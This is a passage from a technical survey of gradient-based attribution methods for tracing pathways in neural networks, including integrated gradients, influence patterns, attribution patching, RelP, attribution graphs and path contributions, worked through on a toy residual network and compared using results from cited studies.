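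A trained network's outputs may still depend on longer paths, because training can succeed with any update that reliably lowers the loss, even one that leaves out much of the true gradient. Fagnou and colleagues also found that longer paths mattered more late in training, which is the relevant stage for tracing a finished network. The truncated gradient then needed a larger k to point in the same direction as the full one, although this changed little in their transformer.

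Transformers also needed a different split between block and skip connection, because their layers tended to learn to cancel part of what the skip connection carried. This cancellation is consistent with the erasure Janiak and colleagues found, and it makes the size of a single path's gradient a poor guide to the total gradient.

### Noisy gradients

A gradient describes the network only near one input. If the gradient changes erratically from one input to the next, a pathway traced from a single gradient may not apply even to an almost identical input.

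Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied this in untrained networks that turn one number into another, with 200 ReLU units in each layer. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, neighboring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers and no skip connections, the gradients looked like white noise, so the gradient at one input was almost useless for predicting the gradient at the next.

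In outline, the theory is that for two typical inputs, about half of a layer's units are active for each input and a quarter are active for both. So only half of the units that pass a gradient for the first input also pass one for the second, and the correlation between the two gradients halves at every layer, falling to about 0.001 after ten layers.

A skip connection adds a path that passes the gradient for both inputs. Without batch normalization, the correlation then falls by a quarter per block instead of a half, to about 0.06 after ten blocks. With batch normalization, it falls much more slowly, roughly as 1/√L. For a 100-layer ResNet, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a typical correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if the network multiplies each residual update by 0.1.

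These results are for untrained networks. Balduzzi and colleagues expected the noise to decrease as a network learns, so their figures don't show how noisy gradients are in the trained models analysts want to explain. A common precaution is to average the gradient over many slightly altered copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

Averaging over nearby inputs doesn't help when the output is flat throughout the neighborhood. Suppose the small network's output were y = min(q, 2) instead of q. The final q is 3, so y is 2. A small change in q doesn't change y, so every gradient in the network is 0. Yet removing block A lowers q to 1 and y from 2 to 1, so the block matters.

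This is a form of saturation, and a serious objection to treating a zero gradient as evidence that no information flows. Saturation also occurs at the output of a language model. When a token's probability is 0.999, it changes at a rate of only about 0.001 per unit of the token's logit. Using the logit as the output avoids this, but a softmax or another nonlinearity inside the network can still saturate.

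The standard fix is to average the gradient over the range from where the signal is absent to its actual value. As block A's activation h grows from 0 to 1, q is 1 + 2h. The output rises at a rate of 2 until h reaches 0.5, and then stays constant. The average gradient is therefore 1, which is how much the output actually drops when block A is removed.

Integrated gradients, which Kobayashi and colleagues used on MLP blocks, makes this a general rule for any baseline. For a signal with value s and a baseline value s₀, the attribution score is

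(s − s₀) × the average of ∂y/∂s along the straight line from s₀ to s

When only one signal changes, the score equals the difference in output between s and s₀, because adding up a function's slope over an interval gives its total change. The score therefore depends on the baseline. If block A's baseline were 0.5 instead of 0, the average gradient would be 0, and replacing the block's activation with 0.5 would not change the output.

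When several signals change together, their scores add up to the total change, but a signal's score may differ from the effect of removing it alone. In the saturated network, the starting state contributes 1 to the final q and block A contributes 2. If both grow from 0 at the same rate, q reaches 2, where y saturates, two-thirds of the way through, so the average gradient with respect to q is 2/3. The starting value gets a score of 2/3 and block A gets 4/3, for a total of 2. But removing block A alone lowers y by 1, and removing the starting value alone doesn't lower y.

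In real models too, which method works better can depend on whether the change is small or large. Jin, Dong and Li (2026) replaced individual tokens in prompts for Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models and measured how much the model's preference for the answer changed. Their method, RIFT, scores a token by its best single route through the attention weights. It predicted the effects of replacement better than attention rollout on all nine test sets. When they used gradients as the standard instead, rollout matched or beat RIFT for two of the Qwen3 models. On their synthetic tasks, multiplying the gradient by the input predicted replacement effects poorly, with rank correlations of 0.18 to 0.33.

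### Influence patterns

The gradient at a unit measures how sensitive the output is to that unit, but the input may not affect the unit. In the small network, block B's activation has a gradient of 3, but a small change in p doesn't affect that activation. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) accounts for the whole pathway by multiplying derivatives from an input word to the output.

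They represent BERT as a graph at two levels of detail. The coarser graph has a node for each token's state after each layer. The finer one adds a node for each attention head and one for the skip connection around the attention block.

A pattern is an ordered list of nodes in which at least one path leads from each node to the next. It stands for every path that passes through all of those nodes, whatever route the path takes in between. The pattern's influence is the sum over those paths:

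I(π) = Σ E[product of the derivatives along the path]

E is an average over inputs on the straight line from a baseline to the actual input, as in integrated gradients. Lu and colleagues use the embedding of BERT's mask token, which stands for a missing word, as the baseline.

A pattern may contain a huge number of paths, but their chain rule proposition makes it unnecessary to list them:

I(π) = E[∂π₂/∂π₁ × ∂π₃/∂π₂ × … × ∂πₙ/∂πₙ₋₁]

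Here π₁ to πₙ are the pattern's nodes. For nodes that hold vectors, the derivatives are matrices, multiplied in the order of the path. This works because the sum over paths can be factored. If three paths lead from the first node to the second and four lead from the second to the third, the pattern contains twelve paths. The sum of their products equals the sum for the first three paths multiplied by the sum for the last four. Each of those two sums is an ordinary derivative, which backpropagation can compute directly.

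In the small network with p = 6, using the gradient at the actual input without averaging, the pattern from p through block A's unit to y has an influence of 1 × 8 = 8. The path that skips block B contributes 2, and the path through block B contributes 6. Adding block B's unit to the pattern leaves only the second path, and the chain rule gives its influence as 1 × 2 × 3 = 6.

### The greedy search

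BERT's finer graph has at least 10¹¹ paths for an ordinary sentence, so Lu and colleagues search for the best one layer by layer. They start with a pattern that contains only an input word and the output, and therefore covers every path between them. At the first layer, they try adding each token's state to the pattern and keep the one that gives the pattern the most influence. They repeat this for the remaining layers, then choose one attention head or the skip connection between each pair of consecutive states. For a word that lowers the chosen output, they look for the strongest negative influence instead.

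Because this search picks the node with the largest total influence, it can miss the best path. Suppose one node has a total influence of 5, divided equally among five onward paths, while another has an influence of 3 through a single path. The search picks the first node and ends up on a path with an influence of only 1. An exact search is possible for the gradient at a single input, but it doesn't work when the method averages products of derivatives over many inputs.

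As a check, Lu and colleagues compared the patterns their search found for 100 words with 1,000 random patterns each. The search's patterns were nearly always more influential, but random patterns are a weak standard in such a large graph.

They applied the method to two kinds of grammar task and to sentiment analysis. The grammar tasks used a six-layer BERT with eight attention heads per layer. In subject–verb agreement, it had to choose "is" or "are" in sentences such as "the author that the guard likes … young". In reflexive anaphora, it had to choose between pronouns such as "himself" and "themselves". For both, the output was the correct answer's logit minus the wrong answer's. For sentiment analysis, a 12-layer BERT classified short film-review excerpts as positive or negative, and the output was the positive label's logit minus the negative label's.

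Some of the patterns suggest how the model makes mistakes. In one agreement sentence with a singular subject, the word "that" influenced the verb through the same route as the subject, as if it were a singular pronoun. In a similar sentence with a plural subject, its influence took a different route, and it behaved more like a clause marker. Lu and colleagues suggest that BERT uses the ungrammatical reading when that reading happens to give the verb the right number, but acknowledge that such observations need more quantitative support.

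### Testing the patterns by ablation

Lu and colleagues then kept only the nodes in the patterns of words with a positive influence on the output, replaced all other nodes with zeros, and ran the model again. They compared the results with runs that kept the same number of nodes chosen in other ways. Guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

| Nodes kept | Agreement across an object clause | Gender of a reflexive pronoun | Sentiment |
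|---|---|---|---|
| All (original model) | 96% | 73% | 92% |
| Influence patterns, token states | 96% | 99% | 97% |
| Highest conductance | 93% | 95% | 94% |
| Highest internal influence | 66% | 50% | 49% |
| Strongest attention path | 61% | 65% | 47% |
| Random | 55% | 56% | 52% |
| Influence patterns, heads and skip connections | 70% | 89% | 86% |

Internal influence is the averaged gradient of the output with respect to a node. Conductance also includes the derivative of that node with respect to the input, so it covers the whole route from input to output. The large gap between the two measures suggests that sensitivity at a node isn't enough to identify a pathway. Influence patterns improve on conductance by a smaller margin, since the influence of a pattern with one internal node equals that node's conductance.

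The pronoun result reveals a problem with this test. The original model is right 73% of the time, and the reduced model 99%. Lu and colleagues chose the nodes using the correct answer and kept only patterns that favored it, which removed much of what caused the original model's errors. The patterns are enough to produce the correct answer, but if they fully described how the model reaches its answers, the reduced model would make the same mistakes as the original.

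### What the share of skip connections measures

Skip connections made up 75.4% of the attention-head and skip-connection nodes in the finer patterns. Lu and colleagues conclude that important information flows through skip connections about three times as often as through attention heads, so attention weights alone are not enough to trace it.

The second conclusion is well supported, but the percentage measures how often a skip connection has more influence than every individual head, not how much of the total influence the skip connections carry. The search keeps only the strongest option at each step. If the skip connection has an influence of 0.3 and each of eight heads has 0.1, the search picks the skip connection, although it carries only 27% of the total.

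It also describes a small part of the network's sensitivity. The finer patterns accounted for 14–21% of the total positive influence in the grammar tasks and about 1% in sentiment analysis. The rest could be divided quite differently between heads and skip connections.

Much of the percentage may come from the format of a pattern, which has one choice per layer. A route from the subject to the missing verb has to move between token positions at least once, and only an attention head can do that. In a six-layer model, a route that moves once uses skip connections for five of its six steps, or 83%, and a route that moves twice uses them for at most 67%. The reported figure lies between these two values, although it also includes the 12-layer sentiment model.

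Jin and colleagues' results show how depth would affect such a figure. For the token that held the answer, RIFT's best route moved between positions exactly once in 94–100% of prompts. In a 28-layer model, such a route stays at the same position for 27 of 28 steps, or 96%, even though the remaining step delivers the answer. RIFT also favors routes with few moves, because its fixed weight for the skip connection puts little penalty on staying in place.

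In Lu and colleagues' graph, "skip connection" refers only to the link around the attention block. The graph has no separate node for the MLP block, so the derivative from a skip node to the next state includes paths through the MLP. A pattern made up mostly of skip nodes may therefore still involve a lot of computation.

Lu and colleagues tested whether attention heads could replace the skip connections. They swapped each skip node in the patterns for all the attention heads in the same layer, and accuracy fell to 48–58% even though this kept more nodes than before. But setting a skip connection to zero also deletes whatever earlier blocks wrote to that token's state. The drop shows that the model relies on the accumulated state, which can include the results of earlier attention heads.

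## Multiplying a signal by a gradient

An update shows how much a block adds to the residual stream, and a gradient shows how strongly the output would respond to a small change in a signal. Either can mislead on its own. In the small network, block C has the largest update and block B's hidden activation has the largest gradient, but only block A changes the output. Most current methods for finding circuits therefore multiply the two.

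### The first-order removal rule

Suppose a block adds an update f to the stream, and g is the gradient of the output y with respect to that update. Changing the update by a small amount δ changes y by about g·δ. Removing the block means changing its update by −f, so

change in y ≈ −g·f

The product g·f therefore estimates how far the output would fall without the block. At the usual starting state, (4, 1), it is exactly right for all three blocks:

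| Block | Update f | Gradient g | Product g·f | Actual fall in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| B | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| C | (7, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The hidden activations and their gradients give the same products: 1 × 2, 0 × 3 and 7 × 0.

This is a first-order estimate, so it takes the slope of y at one point and assumes it stays constant all the way to f = 0. That assumption fails if p starts at 6. Block A adds (0, 6), and each unit it adds to q raises y by 4, of which 1 is direct and 3 comes through block B. The product is 24, but removing A lowers y by only 12, from 13 to 1. The estimate extends block B's slope past the point where B closes, which gives an output of −11.

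Saturation causes the opposite error. In the earlier example with the output capped at 2, every product would be 0, although block A matters.

### Attribution patching

Setting an update to zero can put a network in a state it never normally reaches, so experimenters often patch in a value from another prompt instead. This method, called activation patching, gives the exact change in a metric L, such as the difference between two logits, but it takes a separate forward pass for every component.

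For a component with value n, attribution patching estimates the same change with the first-order rule:

change in L ≈ (n_patch − n_original) · ∂L/∂n

The analyst runs each prompt forward once, then runs one backward pass on the original prompt to get all the gradients. The number of passes doesn't depend on the number of components.

The estimated effect can depend on which prompt counts as the original. Take two runs of the small network, one with p = 4 and one with p = 6. Block A adds 2 to q in the first run and 6 in the second. Using the gradient from the first run, we estimate that patching in the larger update raises y by 4 × 1 = 4. Using the gradient from the second run, we estimate that patching in the smaller update lowers y by 4 × 4 = 16. The true change is 10 in both directions. Integrated gradients would use the average slope between the two values, 2.5, and get 4 × 2.5 = 10.

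### Edge attribution patching

A score for each component doesn't show which later components use its signal. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, a 2023 paper, extends the method to edges. The score of the edge from sender i to receiver j is

(aᵢ − ãᵢ) · ∂L/∂(input of j)

where aᵢ is the sender's value on the original prompt and ãᵢ its value on the second one. The gradient covers only the influence that passes through the receiver. The algorithm computes the absolute score of every edge and keeps the k largest.

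A component's attribution patching score equals the sum of the signed scores of its outgoing edges, because later components all read its update from the residual stream.

With p = 6 and zero in place of a second prompt, block A's edge to the output scores 6 × 1 = 6 and its edge to block B scores 6 × 3 = 18. Its edge to block C scores 0 because C doesn't affect y. The total is 24, as before. But cutting only the edge to B would lower y by 6, the same as cutting only the edge to the output, so the method would rank one edge far above another that has an equal effect.

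The metric can also make the method fail completely. KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, is a natural way to compare an altered model with the original. Before any alteration the two models are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero. Its gradient is therefore zero, and so is every edge's score. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* avoids this by using metrics designed for each task, such as a difference in logits.

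*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes two variants that address curvature by averaging the gradient over several points. EAP-IG takes these points from the straight line between the two prompts' values. EAP-GP starts from the original prompt and uses the model's gradients to choose each step toward the second prompt's output. It takes about twice as much computation as EAP-IG for the same number of steps, but it can help where the straight line crosses a saturated region. Seth and colleagues recommend EAP-IG as the default.

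### Relevance patching

In large models, the plain product can be a very poor estimate. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution patching with activation patching on 100 pairs of indirect object identification prompts, where the second prompt in each pair swaps the two names. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation between the two methods' scores was 0.006.

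Their alternative, relevance patching (RelP), keeps the difference in activations but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. This older technique passes the output's value backward through the network and divides it among the inputs at each step. Its rules are designed to preserve the total.

In practice, RelP runs an ordinary backward pass through a modified network:

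| Operation | Treatment in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| LayerNorm or RMSNorm | hold the scale constant |
| GELU or SiLU | hold the ratio of output to input constant |
| Attention | hold the attention weights constant |
| Product of two signals, as in a gated MLP | halve the gradient |
| Weighted sum | use the ordinary gradient, or a variant that reduces noise or favors positive contributions |

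The normalization rule matters because, without it, gradient times input always sums to zero across RMSNorm's inputs. This happens because scaling the whole state leaves its normalized value unchanged. For the small network's state (4, 3), RMSNorm divides q = 3 by 3.54 to give 0.85. Multiplying each entry by its gradient gives +0.54 for q and −0.54 for p, since a larger p increases the divisor. The normalization rule holds the divisor at 3.54, so q gets the full 0.85 and p gets 0.

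For GELU and SiLU, the rule replaces the slope at a point with the slope of the line from the origin to that point, which is the ratio of output to input. At z = −2, SiLU is −0.24, so the ratio is 0.12, while the local slope is −0.09. If z went to zero, SiLU's output would rise by 0.24. The ratio predicts this exactly, while the local slope predicts a fall of 0.18.

The ratio is exact only when the comparison value is zero. If a patch changed z from −2 to −1, SiLU's output would fall by 0.03. The ordinary gradient at −2 predicts a fall of 0.09, and the ratio predicts a rise of 0.12, so the gradient is closer here.

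Halving the gradient prevents double counting when an input affects both factors of a product. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an input of 3 feeds two factors, 4 × 3 = 12 and 5 × 3 = 15. Their product is 180, all of which would disappear if the input were zero. The gradient is 4 × 15 + 12 × 5 = 120, and multiplying it by the input gives 360, twice the correct amount.

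But halving is wrong for a source that feeds only one factor. If one component supplied all of the 12 and none of the 15, the ordinary product would correctly give it 180, and the halved product only 90. Edin and colleagues, who use the same correction, acknowledge that it is too coarse when a component contributes more to one factor than to the other.

RelP raised the correlation for GPT-2 Large's MLP outputs from 0.006 to 0.956. It also did better than attribution patching across the eight models tested, especially for MLP outputs and the residual stream. A few extreme values can strongly affect a Pearson correlation, so 0.006 doesn't mean nearly every individual score was wrong. Pearson correlation also ignores overall scale, so RelP could reach 0.956 and still get the sizes of the effects wrong.

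The comparison with activation patching covers only one task. In a separate test on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that RelP produced circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, without the extra passes that integrated gradients requires.

RelP doesn't fix the error in the small network. A ReLU's ratio and slope are both 1 when the unit is open and 0 when it is closed, so with the basic rule for weighted sums, block A still gets 24 at p = 6. The fixed rules help with smooth nonlinearities, normalization and products, but they don't account for a unit closing.

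Researchers also use RelP without a second prompt, by multiplying each activation by its modified gradient. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct this way. It started from the sum of the five highest logits and kept the neurons whose scores exceeded 0.5% of that sum. On questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas, automatically grouping these neurons produced clusters for "Dallas", "Texas" and "capital", similar to circuits people had traced by hand.

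### Attribution graphs

The methods described so far multiply a signal by the gradient of the final output. Attribution graphs instead use the gradient of a later unit's pre-activation. Ameisen and colleagues build these graphs from transcoder units, which they call features.

Their version is a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. A single node can then represent a feature that would otherwise need a chain of near-copies through the layers. The transcoder is trained to reproduce the MLP outputs, with a penalty for using many active features. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

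Replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoder changes the model considerably. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on prompts where the original 18-layer model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The best replacement version predicted the same token on 50% of these prompts. Errors in one layer also carry into the next.

The local replacement model is built to study a single prompt. At each layer, it adds a correction for the part of the MLP output that the transcoder fails to reproduce. It also keeps the attention weights and normalization scales at their values from the original run. Its output on that prompt exactly matches the original model's.

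The edge from source feature s to target feature t is then

Aₛₜ = aₛ · ∂zₜ/∂aₛ

where aₛ is the source's activation and zₜ is the target's pre-activation. The backward pass stops at every MLP output, attention pattern and normalization scale, so the derivative includes only direct, linear routes. Token embeddings and the corrections also send edges. All the edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation, as in the earlier division of z among its sources.

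In the small network with p = 6, the edge from A to B is 3 × 2 = 6. Adding 1 from the starting state and −5 from the bias gives z = 2. Deleting A's edge would lower z to −4 and close block B. The local replacement model keeps each feature's own threshold, so recomputing the model without block A gives the correct output of 1. Multiplying by one gradient of the final output gave −11.

A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. With the default settings, pruning leaves about a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behavior the graph explained.

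The 18-layer model completed the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The pruned graph for this prompt has three main paths, one starting at each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path passes through features that promote its word's first letter.

Reproducing the output exactly is weak evidence that the transcoder is accurate, because the corrections would supply the entire MLP output even if the transcoder always wrote zero. The corrections have no incoming edges, so any pathway traced back to one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and may diverge from it elsewhere. They check the graphs by perturbing features in the original model, and report that the results generally agree with the graphs, with some exceptions.

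### What freezing leaves out

A component can affect a head's output through the attention weights or through the values the head reads, and freezing the weights removes the first route. Suppose a head at the last position reads two earlier positions whose values are 10 and 0. Their attention scores are 1 and 0, so the softmax gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the head outputs 7.3. If an earlier component supplied the first score of 1, removing it would make the weights equal and lower the output to 5. With the weights frozen, that component gets no credit, and whatever wrote the value of 10 gets credit for all 7.3.

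In the acronym example, the word "National" had little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect it mainly affects attention patterns, which the graph doesn't explain.

Freezing the normalization scale similarly leaves out a component's effect on the size of the other components' signals. For example, Block C's effect on the normalized value of q would get a score of 0.

These omissions are reasonable if the question is where the moved content came from, but more serious if the behavior depends on which positions the heads attend to. In the known circuit for indirect object identification, one group of heads suppresses the repeated name by changing the queries of the heads that copy a name to the output.

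Chen and colleagues therefore follow the query and key routes as well as the value route. On 100 prompts in GPT-2 small, they ranked the earlier heads that fed the name-copying heads. The suppressing heads appeared in every query-route ranking, with a median rank of 1, but in only 48% of the key-route rankings, with a median rank of 10. A method that freezes attention weights would miss the query route.

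Including these routes requires a rule for dividing credit among them. Chen and colleagues give the query, key and value routes a third each. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) also uses weights that add up to one, both for these routes and for the two routes into a gated MLP. It passes the direction of the chosen token's logit backward through the network, then multiplies the result at each point by the signal there. Its softmax approximation is stable but doesn't preserve the total credit.

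Jantsch and colleagues compared methods by using each one to score the input tokens of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They measured the probability of the correct next token twice, first with the highest-scoring tokens zeroed and then with all the others zeroed. The figures below are the second result minus the first, so higher is better.

| Method | Factual completions | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
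| Random order | 8.56 | 1.75 |
| Gradient alone | 10.80 | −3.27 |
| Input times gradient | 8.69 | 29.15 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 |
| Information Flow Routes | −4.27 | 12.35 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 |

Multiplying the gradient by the input helped greatly in reading comprehension, but on factual completions the product was hardly better than a random order. The last row is Jantsch and colleagues' own method. It also changes how gradients pass through nonlinearities, so its lead may not come from the query and key routes alone.

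### Interactions in the softmax

Letting the gradient through the softmax creates another problem. Edin and colleagues consider a head with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. Removing either of the first two scores leaves the output at 1, because the softmax moves the weight to the other position, which has the same value. The output falls only when both are removed.

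The gradient has the same blind spot. If sⱼ is the weight on position j and gⱼ is the output's sensitivity to that weight, the gradient with respect to the score aⱼ is

∂y/∂aⱼ = sⱼ · Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

Positions that affect the output equally cancel in the sum. If they have nearly all the weight, the gradient for each is close to zero, even when the output depends on them as a group. Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they tested, although the count depends on their thresholds.

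Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes the backward pass in three ways. It freezes normalization scales, halves the gradient at products and recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, which makes its weights more even. For example, at a temperature of 2, weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 become 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09. The third position then counts for more in the sum, so the gradients for the first two cancel less completely.

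GIM uses these modified gradients in edge attribution patching. Edin and colleagues tested it on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers four kinds of task and four models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B. The main measure, CPR, compares the performance of circuits of different sizes with that of the full model.

| Method | Average CPR |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.27 |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.40 |
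| Edge attribution patching | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 1.30 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 1.56 |
| GIM | 2.13 |

Exact patching of one edge at a time took too much compute to run on most of the benchmark. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, it scored 2.30, slightly above GIM's 2.24. In Qwen2.5 0.5B, it scored 1.21 on the same task, where GIM scored 2.02, and 0.85 on multiple-choice questions, where GIM scored 2.47. Measuring each edge exactly doesn't necessarily produce the best circuit, because the edges interact once many are missing.

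A CPR above 1 means the circuit favors the correct answer more strongly than the full model does. A method can achieve this by keeping components that support the answer and dropping those that oppose it. This helps identify the supporting components, but it doesn't reproduce the model's behavior. On CMD, a second measure that penalizes any departure from the full model, GIM did only about as well as EAP-IG. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM's advantage on CPR comes from separating positive from negative contributions.

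The benchmark also replaces excluded edges with their values from a second prompt. Seth and colleagues warn that using different replacement values can reverse the ranking of methods.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the softmax change. Edin and colleagues tested the three changes separately on input tokens, where the experiments took less compute. One measure was how much the prediction worsened when they removed the highest-scoring tokens. For yes/no questions in Gemma 2 2B, the full method scored 0.59. It scored 0.09 without halving, 0.37 without the frozen normalization, and 0.53 without the softmax change. The softmax change usually made the smallest difference in the other tests too.

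They also point out that the joint effect isn't always the right one to estimate. GIM treats every perturbation as if it changed all the interacting attention scores, but a change early in the network may affect only one of them.

### Direct and total effects

After choosing the signals and rules, an analyst still has to decide whether a component gets credit for what later blocks do with its signal. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) compared the two choices in Pythia-1B, using RelP to find neurons that help the model choose "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet".

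Their main scores are direct. The backward pass stops at all other MLP blocks, so a neuron gets credit only for influence that travels through the residual stream and attention. For total scores, they also let the gradient pass through later MLP blocks.

In the small network with p = 6, block A has a direct score of 6 and a total score of 24, while removing it lowers y by 12. The direct score leaves out A's effect through B. The total score includes that effect, but block B also scores 6 for its own update, so the two blocks' scores count the same part of the output twice. Yao and colleagues describe the same trade-off and see no clearly unbiased choice.

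In Pythia-1B, the two rankings shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024. Yao and colleagues reduced the circuit to 18 neurons and one attention head, and all 18 were in the top 35 of both rankings. The total ranking is a better check than the direct ranking, where high positions were expected because they had used direct scores to select most of the candidates.

Interventions didn't clearly favor either ranking. Yao and colleagues swapped the activations of selected neurons and attention heads between singular and plural sentences, then measured how far the model's verb preference moved toward the other sentence's. With the top 1,024 neurons, direct scoring gave 98.7% of the full shift and total scoring gave 94.9%. These neurons added to the shift from the attention heads alone, and the top 16 gave 64.6% of that added shift with direct scoring and 66.3% with total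 scoring.

Other choices mattered less in this model. Yao and colleagues normally multiplied the gradient by a neuron's whole activation, which assumes a baseline of zero. Multiplying by the difference in activation between the two sentences instead gave the same top 50 neurons, and the two rankings had 944 of the top 1,024 in common. Integrated gradients shared 44 of its top 50 with RelP. The methods largely agree on the strongest neurons, but a circuit with hundreds of neurons depends much more on which routes the gradient is allowed to take.

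### Contributions of whole paths

A single score for each component can hide opposing effects along different routes. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, score each complete path from input to output. For an input x and a baseline x′, the contribution of a path that starts at input i is

C(path) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × the average of the product of derivatives along the path

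The averaged product is the one that Lu and colleagues used for influence patterns, here multiplied by the change in the input.

All the path contributions add up to the difference in output between the baseline and the actual input. Adding up only the contributions of paths through one part of the network gives a score for that part. This sum is the integrated-gradients score for an input, the conductance for a hidden unit, and the score from an existing method, CODEC, for a convolutional channel. A channel's score is therefore the sum of its units' scores.

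Averaging makes a large difference in the small network. The table uses a starting state of (6, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), where the output is 0.

| Path | Input times gradient at (6, 1) | Complete Path Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Skips every block | 1 | 1 |
| Crosses A only | 12 | 6 |
| Crosses B only | 3 | 0.46 |
| Crosses A and B | 36 | 5.54 |
| Sum | 52 | 13 |

The actual output is 13. Block A is open for only the second half of the line from the baseline to (6, 1), and block B for only the last 15%. Using the gradient at (6, 1) amounts to assuming that both are open the whole way. Averaging the gradient along the line corrects this, and the paths through block A then add up to 11.54, close to the 12 by which the output would drop if A were removed.

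The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, so Liu and colleagues don't calculate them all. Their search builds paths one unit at a time and computes an upper limit on what any completion of a partial path could contribute. It always extends the partial path with the highest limit. Once a complete path contributes more than every remaining limit, no unexplored path can be stronger. The greedy search for influence patterns did not guarantee this.

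The search has no useful worst-case bound on its running time, but on a laptop it handled a 12-layer network with about 10²⁸ paths. Liu and colleagues applied the method to image classifiers and a model of the mouse retina, so it is not yet clear whether it is practical for large language models.

One example is a first-layer unit in a small network trained to recognize handwritten digits. The unit was very active for images of a 3 but contributed little to the score for "3". This was because its 16,384 downstream paths included strong positive and negative contributions that mostly cancelled, not because later units barely responded to it.

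Even a complete set of path contributions doesn't predict the effect of every removal. In one of Liu and colleagues' toy networks, the output is a + b − ab, and a hidden unit supplies the product ab. For a = −1 and b = 2, with a baseline of zero, the direct path from a contributes −1 and the path through the hidden unit contributes +1. The total for a is 0, but setting a to zero lowers the output from 3 to 2.

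The total of 0 is a's Shapley value, which averages its effect over the orders in which the inputs could be added. Adding a before b lowers the output by 1, and adding it after b raises the output by 1. Removing a from the full network measures only this increase.

The baseline also affects how paths compare. In the small network at (6, 1), the path through A alone and the path through both A and B contribute similar amounts, 6 and 5.54, when the baseline is (0, 0). With a baseline of (5, 1), where block B is about to open, they contribute 2 and 6.

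## Studies that change the signal and compare the pathways

Isolating the effect of the signal requires keeping the network, prompts, scoring rule and final test the same. Few studies do this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They ran the same circuit search on four signals in Llama 3.1 8B and compared how many components each circuit needed.

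### One circuit search on four signals

The model had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. For example, "The secretaries near the cars" needs "have", not "has". The sentences follow four templates, and each sentence is paired with one whose subject is singular instead of plural, or the reverse. For each template, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs to find a circuit and 40 others to test it.

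The four signals were the MLP blocks' hidden activations, the MLP blocks' updates (which Arora and colleagues call MLP outputs), the attention blocks' updates, and the residual stream. A node is one entry of a signal at one token position. Arora and colleagues scored each node by integrated gradients between the two sentences, using the difference between the two verbs' logits as the output. They then kept the k highest-scoring nodes and set each of the others to its average.

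Faithfulness measures how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remains:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_model − m_empty)

Here m is the average logit difference, and the empty circuit has every node set to its average. If m is 4 in the full model, 0.5 in the empty circuit and 3.3 in the circuit under test, faithfulness is 2.8/3.5, or 0.8. Arora and colleagues also tested completeness by ablating the circuit and keeping everything else. A good circuit scores close to 0, because little of the preference should remain without it.

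Circuits made of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than those made of MLP updates. When Arora and colleagues scored the nodes with RelP instead of integrated gradients, about 200 hidden units were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. A six-token prompt has about 2.75 million hidden units in total.

The advantage over MLP updates also appeared in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It remained in Llama when Arora and colleagues scored each sentence without its partner, and when they set the excluded nodes to zero instead of an average.

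Circuit searches over hidden activations and over MLP updates can be compared fairly. The update is a weighted sum of the hidden activations, so setting every activation to its average also sets the update to its average. The two searches therefore share an empty circuit and a full model.

The other signals are harder to compare because fixing the whole residual stream removes everything that distinguishes one sentence from another, while fixing only the MLP blocks leaves attention running. The same faithfulness score therefore accounts for more of the computation when the nodes come from the residual stream. The 200 hidden units are not a complete circuit for agreement, because they rely on attention heads that the experiment left intact.

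Arora and colleagues also changed individual hidden units. On 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", they scaled one unit that had a high score and a description related to state capitals. This changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of them.

### Number of units, preferred axes or attribution rule

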